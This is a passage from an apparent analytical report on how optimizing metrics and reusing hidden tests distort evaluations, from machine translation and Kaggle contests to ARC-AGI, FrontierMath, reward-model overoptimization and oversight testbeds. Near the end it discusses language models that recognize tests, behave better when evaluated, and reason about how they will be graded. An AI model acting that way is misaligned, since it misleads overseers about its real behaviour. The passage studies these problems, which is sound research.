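MBR with MetricX cut MetricX's own error score by 58%. Two metrics from the COMET family also showed clear gains, while COMET-22 and BLEURT fell slightly and BLEU fell by almost a third. The lower BLEU score doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because they may have been good but worded differently from the references.

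To find out, the researchers had people mark the errors in 11 or 15 translations of each of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four cases, including MBR with MetricX from Chinese to English. The raters also judged the translations chosen with MetricX-QE worse than the greedy ones, although six other learned metrics had scored them higher.

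One Chinese sentence means roughly that the seller hasn't shipped an item yet and can do so in the afternoon. The greedy translation was clumsy but accurate, and the rater gave it 1 error point. MBR with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a version in which the item wasn't in stock, which received 11 error points. MetricX scored this version better than the greedy one, 0.26 against 0.66.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that such mistakes occur because MBR with MetricX compares candidates only with one another, not with the source text. A fluent mistake that appears in many candidates can therefore be selected. Selection with a single metric made translations less accurate in most language pairs, though generally more fluent in widely used languages.

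Combining metrics worked better. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates by each metric, then chose the one with the best average rank. Raters judged one combination, which included both learned and overlap metrics, significantly better than greedy decoding, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. In the example above, COMET-22 and CometKiwi both scored the out-of-stock version below the greedy one, so their ranks counted against it.

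Deutsch and Freitag had helped develop MetricX, so they had no obvious reason to look for faults in it. The study's main weakness is that only one person rated each translation.

### When a second metric helps

Researchers who optimize one metric often report their results on another. The more the two metrics make the same errors, the less reliable the second is as an estimate of translation quality.

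Suppose a metric's score for each candidate is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of τ and σ. As with lucky contest winners, real quality makes up a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead. Now score the same winner with a second metric that has errors of the same size. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of ρ, the second metric will on average show this share of the lead:

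(τ² + ρσ²) / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are equal, a four-point lead on the first metric corresponds to a real gain of two points. The lead on the second metric is two points if the two metrics' errors are unrelated, 3.2 if their correlation is 0.6, and four if the errors are identical.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem of using the same or related metrics to both build and evaluate a system "metric interference". Learned metrics are likely to share errors because developers train them on similar data with similar architectures. In the paper's English–Chinese test, MBR with COMET raised a translation model's COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain that large normally means that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. But BLEURT fell from 72.9 to 72.6 and chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. In the other three language pairs, COMET and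 BLEURT each rose when the researchers optimized the other, so checking BLEURT would not have revealed the problem.

For about a third of the English–Chinese translations, the COMET score rose while the chrF score fell. Where the chrF score didn't change, the COMET score still rose by almost two points on average. The researchers found a similar distortion when they compared COMET scores with human ratings of systems from WMT24.

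They also used the WMT24 results to test whether switching metrics would have helped. They took every comparison between another system and a version of Unbabel's translation model Tower that had used COMET for MBR. The table shows how well each metric matched the human verdicts. A score of 1 means the metric ranked the two systems as people did and with the same confidence.

| Metric used to rank the systems | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest rivals |
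|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, which Tower had optimized | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

A useful second metric has to be accurate and make different errors from the first. Switching from COMET to another learned metric would not have helped, because the two would make similar errors. chrF makes different errors, but it measures translation quality too poorly to be much use alone.

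Pombal and colleagues' correction, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations not selected with COMET. It then estimates the COMET score that the optimized translations would normally have received. Its advantage over plain COMET is tiny, and there are only 32 comparisons with the strongest rivals.

### First by metric, lower with people

WMT's rankings show the same problem. In 2024 and 2025, the organizers published a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics in the summer and the ranking based on human evaluation in November.

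| Year | First in the automatic ranking | The same system with human raters | Most wins with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Unbabel-Tower70B, in all 11 language pairs | Won 8 pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 pairs |
| 2025 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, in all but one pair | Considerably below the top systems | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 pairs |

Systems can share a win if the ratings do not clearly separate them.

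Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) said in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. When it did, they warned in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2024) that automatic scores are biased. They thought Tower had probably come first everywhere in the automatic ranking because they had ranked the systems with COMET, the same metric Tower had used for MBR. In fact, half of the automatic score came from CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, and the other half from MetricX. They had chosen two metrics with different architectures to reduce bias, but this was not enough.

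For 2025 the organizers increased the number of scores to five, two from large language models acting as judges and one each from MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. This time Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in advance in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the ranking might favour systems that used MBR or quality estimation to choose among candidates. Eleven teams reported using MBR, and nine reported using quality estimation.

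Shy-hunyuan-MT is harder to explain because the organizers' summary of methods lists neither technique for it. The summary does list elaborate data filtering and preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two translations. Developers often use a metric for both steps, so a system can be tuned to a metric before it translates any of the test. Pombal and colleagues found that filtering had a milder effect than MBR. On each metric they tested, the model trained on data selected with that metric scored highest, but on most metrics filtering also beat a random choice of training data.

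The organizers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate, because there were too many to rate them all. In 2024 they excluded proprietary systems outside the top third of the ranking and open systems outside the top two thirds. Human raters could therefore correct the position of an overrated system, but not that of an underrated one that had been excluded.

### What optimization still achieves

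The systems that fell were still good. Tower won eight language pairs with human raters, more than any other participating team. The seven-billion-parameter Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best 2025 system with open weights and fewer than 20 billion parameters, and WMT recommended it as a starting point for the next year's entrants. The metrics had overestimated the quality of these systems, but not by enough to make a poor system look excellent.

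Several earlier studies, some co-authored by Freitag, found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR or quality estimation to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that much of that gain came from better fluency and style, which newer language models already have. If so, optimizing a metric works best while systems still make the kinds of mistakes the metric detects. Training a system to optimize a metric can also improve its translations. Direct Quality Optimization, a method published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement.

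Human ratings also have problems. In 2024 annotators marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Most translations got only one rating. Only four people rated the English–Icelandic translations, and each system received 376 ratings. If such ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a system's average has a standard error of about one point, so small gaps between systems could be due to chance. Differences in raters' personal standards add to the uncertainty, as they did when CASP's experts ranked models by eye.

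An automatic check can also catch people's mistakes. Before the 2024 human evaluation, the organizers had GPT-4 look for errors in the references, and the Hindi ones scored worst. The agency insisted that its translations were flawless, but the human raters later put them in the third group. Automatic judges can also underrate good human translations. In 2025 Command A, a language model that its developers had not optimized for Icelandic, scored the Icelandic reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Human raters put that reference 20 points ahead of the best machine translation.

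### WMT's changes for 2026

For 2026 the organizers ended the two most important uses of automatic metrics. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system and that metrics would no longer be used to choose which ones to drop. WMT (2026) allowed an exception for obviously broken systems and said there would be no preliminary automatic ranking. Entrants could therefore no longer win an early first place by matching a metric.

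To make this affordable, WMT planned to collect progressively fewer ratings of systems that looked weak. It also planned to use contrastive ratings, which the title of *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes as human evaluation of several translations at once. Judging translations side by side should reduce the noise from some raters being stricter than others.

Teams still have to choose among their own candidate translations, and they increasingly use language models for this instead of metrics such as COMET. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generated a pool of translations for each passage, had language models compare them two at a time, and chose the one with the most votes. On the 2025 test, this clearly outperformed scoring each candidate separately. But metric interference can also affect language models used as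 judges. When Pombal and colleagues used the language model Prometheus 2 for MBR from Chinese to English, the Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

A judge entered in WMT's 2026 evaluation task shows how hard such a bias can be to recognize. Human translators had produced some of the 2026 translations from scratch and others by correcting machine output. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that the judge gave the corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and the translations from scratch 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may have marked down translations that departed from the structure of the original, as those written from scratch tend to do. The paper leaves the question to the human ratings.

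## Hidden evaluations and how they wear out

Hiding part of an evaluation prevents only the gaming that requires knowing that part. WMT keeps its human reference translations secret, but teams could still tune their output to COMET because anyone can download that metric. Organizers can hide five things from entrants, and many competitions hide two or three of them.

### What organizers can hide

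| What the organizers hide | What this stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | Copying the answers from the test files | Labelling items by hand, finding the answers elsewhere, extracting them from scores |
| The test items | Hand labelling and training on the items | Adaptive submissions, tuning to the metric |
| The scoring rule | Tuning to the exact formula | Tuning to measures that entrants expect, leaked answers |
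| The existence of a further test | Choosing a method by its scores on that test | Tuning to a metric that both tests share |
| Answers that do not exist yet | Leaks and memorization | Tuning to the metric |

None of these removes luck, and a small hidden test makes it worse.

Hiding only the answers gives the least protection. An entrant who has the items can study them for as long as the contest lasts, and Whitehill showed that entrants can infer the answers from scores alone. If the items are secret too, entrants usually have to submit a program, which the host runs on the hidden items.

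Few organizers hide the scoring rule. CASP comes closest, because its assessors may add new metrics after teams submit their predictions. An unexpected measure can expose a weakness that teams had no reason to fix, as torsion angles did in 2018. But it can also penalize teams for neglecting something nobody had asked for, and it stops being a surprise once the assessors publish it.

GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems, is an example of an additional test that developers did not know about. Such a test works best the first time, because developers can use it once its scores and items become available.

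### Why private scores must stay unseen

Kaggle's private leaderboard works because entrants choose their final entries without seeing the private scores. Suppose an entrant has 200 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the private set has 8,000 items. Each private score has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. Because the entrant cannot see these scores, whichever version they pick will score 80% on average.

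An entrant who could see the private scores of all 200 versions would pick the luckiest version. On average, that version's score would be about 1.2 points too high if the versions' errors were independent, and about 0.6 points too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. Either amount can decide a prize when the leaders are close. If the entrant could also keep submitting, the private set would become a second public leaderboard, with the same error bounds.

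Kaggle once accidentally exposed private leaderboard scores during contests. Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* describes how users found the scores in data that Kaggle's servers returned. Kaggle fixed the fault, but many contestants worried about whether earlier results were legitimate, even though the hidden labels had not leaked.

The protection also ends when a contest does. Once Kaggle publishes the private scores, anyone who uses them to choose a method is reusing the test set.

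### Answers that entrants can find elsewhere

A private leaderboard does not prevent cheating if the answers are available outside the contest. PetFinder.my, a pet adoption website, sponsored a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly animals would find homes. According to DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy*, the team Bestpetting won the $10,000 first prize when the contest ended in March 2019. Vice's *Kaggle Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reported that Kaggle later disqualified the team for fraudulently obtaining test data and disguising it.

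Another competitor, Benjamin Minixhofer, discovered the fraud while helping PetFinder.my put the winning programs to use. The team's code contained true answers in disguised form. Kaggle took away the team's win and permanently banned one of its members.

Hiding the test items would have made this harder but not impossible. The animals' histories were connected to a public website, so a team could have collected all the listings it could find and written a program to recognize them. A safer test would have used animals listed after the submission deadline, but the sponsor would have had to wait months for the results.

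Clues can also remain in the files. In one contest on another platform, a participant noticed that the training rows were sorted by label, with 570 zeros followed by 393 ones. The test rows appeared to be sorted the same way, so an entrant could get a perfect score by working out where the zeros stopped, without training a model.

Replacing the data doesn't always solve the problem. In a forum post, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*, a participant says the host voided every submission after malpractice and released a new dataset. Two or three weeks later, the top public score was again about 0.95. The participant guessed that entrants had again found a way to use future prices.

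### Answers that do not exist yet

CASP comes close to this, but laboratories already have many of the structures, so one of them can still become public too soon. In the 2018 refinement category, Read and colleagues began with 31 targets and had to cancel two because the experimental structures came out earlier than expected. Refinement is especially vulnerable because teams start from models that servers submitted in the main contest, so the structure has to stay unpublished through a second round of predictions.

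Cancelling a target protects the ranking if the organizers learn about the publication in time, but it makes the sample smaller. A shorter prediction period reduces the risk. For 2026, CASP planned one for RNA and DNA targets because laboratories can determine some of those structures quickly. However, a shorter period gives teams less time for slow calculations or expert judgment.

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) runs a similar test every week. The public protein archive releases the sequences of forthcoming structures a few days before the structures themselves. CAMEO sends these sequences to automatic prediction servers and scores their predictions once the structures are public. The short gap makes early publication less of a problem, and developers don't have to wait two years for a result.

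The weekly samples are small. For one archived week, CAMEO lists ten targets: three easy, six medium and one hard. Eleven of the 25 listed servers and baselines returned models. OpenComplex averaged 84.0 on lDDT, and IntFOLD7 averaged 83.4. If the difference between two servers varies from target to target with a standard deviation of 5 points, its average over ten targets has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a 0.6-point lead is too small to show which server is better. Over a year of such weeks, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points.

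A method can also do well on an unpublished structure if someone has already predicted it. One of CAMEO's baselines, Naive AlphaFoldDB 100, appears from its name to look up an existing prediction for exactly the same sequence. That week it found one for seven of the ten targets and averaged 87.0 on them. This average is not directly comparable with the servers' averages over all ten, since the other three targets may have been harder.

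### ARC Prize's three sets of tasks

Few AI benchmarks can rely on future events to supply new answers, so their organizers write tasks and try to keep them secret. The researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. The third, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

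The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests, divides the tasks into three sets.

| Set | Who has access to the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | The foundation, and AI companies' servers during a test | Ranking commercial models |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | Final ranking in the yearly Kaggle contest |

The semi-private set exists because the foundation cannot run most commercial models on its own computers and has to send the tasks to the companies' servers. The foundation requires the companies not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. Its other main defence is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

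Even a small risk of exposing the tasks in each test adds up for a popular benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 38 model releases by 14 companies between 9 June and 20 November 2026, all with scores on ARC-AGI-2. If each test had an independent 1% chance (a figure invented for illustration) of leaving a copy of the tasks where a developer could later train on it, the chance of at least one such copy would be about 32%.

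The private set is safer because contest programs run without internet access and cannot send the tasks anywhere. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls it "theoretically free from leakage". The same restriction means it cannot be used to test the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that instead used an open model with 176 billion parameters, which had to run on four modest graphics processors within twelve hours. To make it fit, the developers removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per number.

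*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across the contest's two tracks in 2026. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Since these programs ran offline on tasks that few people had seen, leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of the rise.

The foundation watches for leaks from the semi-private set by comparing scores on it with scores on the public tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models often score higher on them than their ability warrants. If the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

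The gap between public and hidden scores becomes a less useful sign of leaks as scores rise. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 test, so its public score can be at most 4.2 points higher. The gap will shrink as models approach 100%, whether or not anything has leaked.

Before accepting an open-source system's result, the foundation also compares the system's scores on the two sets. On ARC-AGI-2, the scores must be within three points of each other. If each set were a random sample of 100 tasks and a system could solve half of all such tasks, its two scores would differ by more than three points about two thirds of the time. Matching the sets for difficulty, as the foundation tries to do, makes such differences rarer, but a failed check is still weak evidence of overfitting.

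### Tuning the setup around secret tasks

A developer who has never seen the test items can still improve a model's score by changing the software around the model, often called a harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. It matters a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules of a game over many moves.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same model's score tripled when two settings were turned on. One kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, condensed a long history so that the model could continue.

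The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. The foundation now reports two results. One comes from its standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry notes forward. The other comes from the provider adapter, which uses the company's own memory features.

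ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores on the same semi-private games, and Faisal reports the later ones.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of setup can change the order of the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The foundation's results page lists Fable at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, without identifying the harness used.

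The higher scores are real. Customers who use GPT-6.2 Astra can also use the memory features, so a test without them understates what the product can do. The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions. Problems arise when someone compares scores from the two setups. The results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

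OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says in its opening summary that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to the weight OpenAI put on this figure, given that the model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. The foundation behind the benchmark had published both scores on launch day. Because the test is secret, outsiders would otherwise have had no way to put the headline score in context.

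There is also some selection among runs. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each harness, with one run per combination. With the adapter, the six scores averaged 98.3%, and the best was only 1.6 points higher. On the standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Chollet's rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because whether a company developed a setting for the benchmark depends partly on its intentions. A company can also try many general settings and keep those that suit this kind of game. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that its evaluations are not a development tool and that companies should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. For at least some developers, the public games are a poor substitute for this feedback. According to ARC Prize (2026), one prizewinner in the Kaggle contest said that scores on the public games did not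 reliably predict the leaderboard. Developers have more to gain from extra scores on the hidden tasks when the public ones are less useful.

### FrontierMath and access to the answers

With a secret test, outsiders have to trust whoever holds the answers. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, became the subject of a dispute about this in January 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, far more than earlier models. Many readers then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

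According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 questions and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it was to receive only the problems. Withholding the solutions would prevent OpenAI from looking up the answers, but a company with enough money could hire mathematicians to work them out.

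In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. One reader urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. A comment on another post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, objected that a company could avoid contamination by keeping a promise not to train on problems, yet still reuse them adaptively to decide which version of a model, or of a program that grades a model's reasoning, works best.

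OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing partly supports this, since work on the problems began only a few months before the o3 announcement. But the holdout set was unfinished when OpenAI announced the score, and the project's lead said Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it had run its own test.

A holdout of 50 problems can expose only a large distortion. If a model truly solves 25% of such problems, the standard error of its score is 6.1 points on those 50 and 2.7 points on the other 250. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 6.7 points, so a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

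The dispute was about whether one score was sound. Later results have settled the broader question of whether OpenAI's models can do advanced mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. By then, OpenAI's models had also helped solve long-standing open problems, which had no known solutions to leak.

### What secrecy costs

Every hidden item that an organizer uses gets a little less secret, so hidden tests tend to be small. If a system has a true accuracy of p, its score on n randomly chosen items has a standard error of

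√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a system with 50% accuracy, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points on a 100-item test and about 1.6 on a 1,000-item test. The semi-private set for the first ARC-AGI had 100 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A system that could solve half of all such tasks would score between 40% and 60% on a set of that size about 95% of the time.

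If an organizer with 1,000 secret items uses all of them every year, the scores are precise but every item is exposed in the first year. Using 100 new items each year instead provides ten years of fresh tests, but the error in each year's scores is about three times as large. Testing all systems on the same items helps with comparisons, because an unusually easy set raises every system's score.

Running the tests can also be expensive. ARC Prize's policy limits a single run to $10,000, but its twelve reported runs of GPT-6 Astra each cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, for a total of almost $360,000. These costs discourage repeats, so the foundation uses one run instead of an average.

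The cost of retesting can also mean that old and new scores come from different test conditions. In posts reproduced under the title *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation announced that it had changed the standard instructions given to models. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. An earlier model's lower score could therefore reflect the old instructions or, since the test had only 55 semi-private games, chance.

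Outsiders cannot check secret items for mistakes. OpenAI could find faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. A developer who suspects a faulty item in a hidden test has little evidence beyond a low score. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by testing its tasks on people. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people who tried the first version's private tasks scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each task. These results are good evidence that the tasks can be solved, but the testing also means that more people have seen them.

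The foundation also has a panel of three academics who review its methods but not each result. It accepts donations from AI companies and says that donors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over testing. Outsiders can check the list of donors but have to take the rest largely on trust. CASP requires less trust from outsiders because it publishes the predictions and numerical results after each round, when the answers no longer need to be secret. A benchmark that plans to reuse its items cannot do this until it retires them.

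Each published score also reveals some information about the hidden answers. A count of correct answers on 100 items has 101 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits. The answers to 100 yes-or-no questions contain up to 100 bits, so no method can guarantee recovering them all from fewer than 16 scores, and practical attacks need many more. Rounding the score to the nearest five points lowers the maximum to about 4.4 bits. Publishing a separate mark for each question could reveal all 100 answers at once.

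The answers to puzzles like ARC-AGI's are much harder to work out from published scores, because each puzzle has an enormous number of possible answers. For such tests, copied tasks are a greater danger than the scores.

A hidden test can also wear out without a leak, because systems learn to do its tasks. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best AI models could solve almost none. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the provider adapter. Adapter scores can therefore no longer separate the best models, though scores on the standard harness still can. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

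## Fixed tests of AI oversight under optimization pressure

CASP's assessors can score a prediction because a laboratory eventually publishes the structure. People who supervise AI systems often have no such answer to compare the work with. A model may write a program too long for anyone to read closely, or propose an experiment whose flaws would take years to appear. Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

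Researchers still need correct answers to compare methods of supervision, so they choose tasks that somebody can check and assign the supervision to a person or model that can't check them. An oversight testbed is a fixed set of such tasks with a score. Researchers can tune a method to that score, just as translation teams tuned their systems to COMET.

### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training

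Ajeya Cotra proposed one kind of testbed, called sandwiching, in 2021. Non-experts use a model with more knowledge of a subject than they have, and experts with more knowledge than either check the result. For example, people without medical training might use a model to answer medical questions while doctors grade the answers. A good supervision method brings the non-experts closer to the doctors' level even though the model is sometimes wrong.

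Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the published answers in place of live experts. People who could chat with an unreliable model did better than both the model alone and people without it.

Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the human supervisor with a small model:

1. Train a weak model, the teacher, on correct labels.
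2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a stronger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Train another copy of the stronger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

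Dividing by the gap magnifies noise. On 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is 0.07 in PGR when the gap is 20 points and 0.27 when it is five. PGR also doesn't identify the source of an improvement, so a student that ignores the teacher and finds the answers some other way can score 1 even though the result provides no evidence about supervision.

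### How optimizing a learned score first helps and then hurts

The best-known measurements of the effects of optimizing an imperfect score are from 2022. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Optimizing too far for the reward model's score can make the answers worse, which is called overoptimization.

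Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without the expense of collecting human judgments. They used a reward model with six billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of those pairs, optimized against the proxies, and tracked the gold reward.

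They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, much as translation teams rerank candidates. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's parameters repeatedly to raise the proxy's score. To measure how far either method had moved the model's answers from where they started, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

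best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how quickly optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the damage builds up. The starting model has R = 0. R peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance (d) | Gold reward |
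|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first ten samples provide almost three quarters of the possible gain. After answer quality peaks, the proxy's score keeps rising while the answers slowly get worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also tested what moved the peak. Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. With reinforcement learning, changing the proxy's size changed β but not α. This has a large effect on the peak's position because β is inside an exponent in the formula for it. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5.

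More training data for the proxy also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Making the optimized model five times larger barely moved the peak. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model, a common precaution, helped no more than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Later work found similar curves in other settings. Some newer methods train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this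 exact formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law that includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies.

### When large errors are common

Optimizing for an imperfect score doesn't always reduce quality. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of the chosen answer keeps rising with its proxy score. Part of the gain in proxy score comes from lucky errors, in the same proportion as for the lucky contest winners described earlier. The gold reward did fall in their experiments, so the errors there must have been of some other kind.

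One possibility is heavy-tailed error, in which enormous errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a proxy scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the remaining one by a huge amount that varies from case to case. If the sample contains any overrated answers, best-of-n picks the most overrated, whose true quality is only average.

| Answers sampled | Chance of an overrated answer in the sample | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
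|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

An organizer who checked this proxy on 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of finding no errors, but would learn little about what happens when someone searches through 5,000 answers.

### Does the argument apply to oversight testbeds?

The case against trusting a fixed oversight testbed rests on four premises:

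1. The tasks and the score stay the same while researchers try many methods.
2. Researchers keep a method because it scores well.
3. Some changes raise the score without improving supervision.
4. The search finds some of those changes.

If all four hold, the chosen method will partly fit the testbed's flaws. This is Goodhart's law applied to research methods, and the law doesn't predict how large the effect will be. Years of reusing ImageNet caused little overfitting, so the effect may be small for oversight testbeds too. If it is, the argument is correct but has little practical importance.

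Oversight testbeds may do worse because agents can run thousands of experiments and may try things that no researcher would consider a method. People working on ImageNet mostly tried changes they had some reason to believe in, and each experiment took effort. Running many experiments doesn't necessarily cause overfitting. Bertran and colleagues' agents hardly overfitted, but their validation sets were far larger than those available for many oversight tests.

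An oversight score is also a less direct measure of what researchers want to know than an image-recognition score, since they can test a program meant to recognize photographs on photographs. To develop a method for supervising systems more capable than any expert, researchers have to test it on systems that experts can still check, then assume that it will carry over. Testing on new tasks of the same kind does not check that assumption.

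Finally, a language model, unlike an image classifier, may recognize that it is being tested. If it behaves better when a prompt looks like an evaluation, a training method could raise its safety score by making it more alert to tests, without changing its behavior in ordinary use. New test items would not reveal this if they also looked like tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tells readers to interpret the absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. It also tracks "metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded.

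### Agents optimizing a weak-to-strong score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a direct test of optimization pressure in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to raise PGR, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The agents had no labels for the training or test data, but they could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked.

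Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days. Anthropic, where most of the work took place, puts the cost at about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent time.

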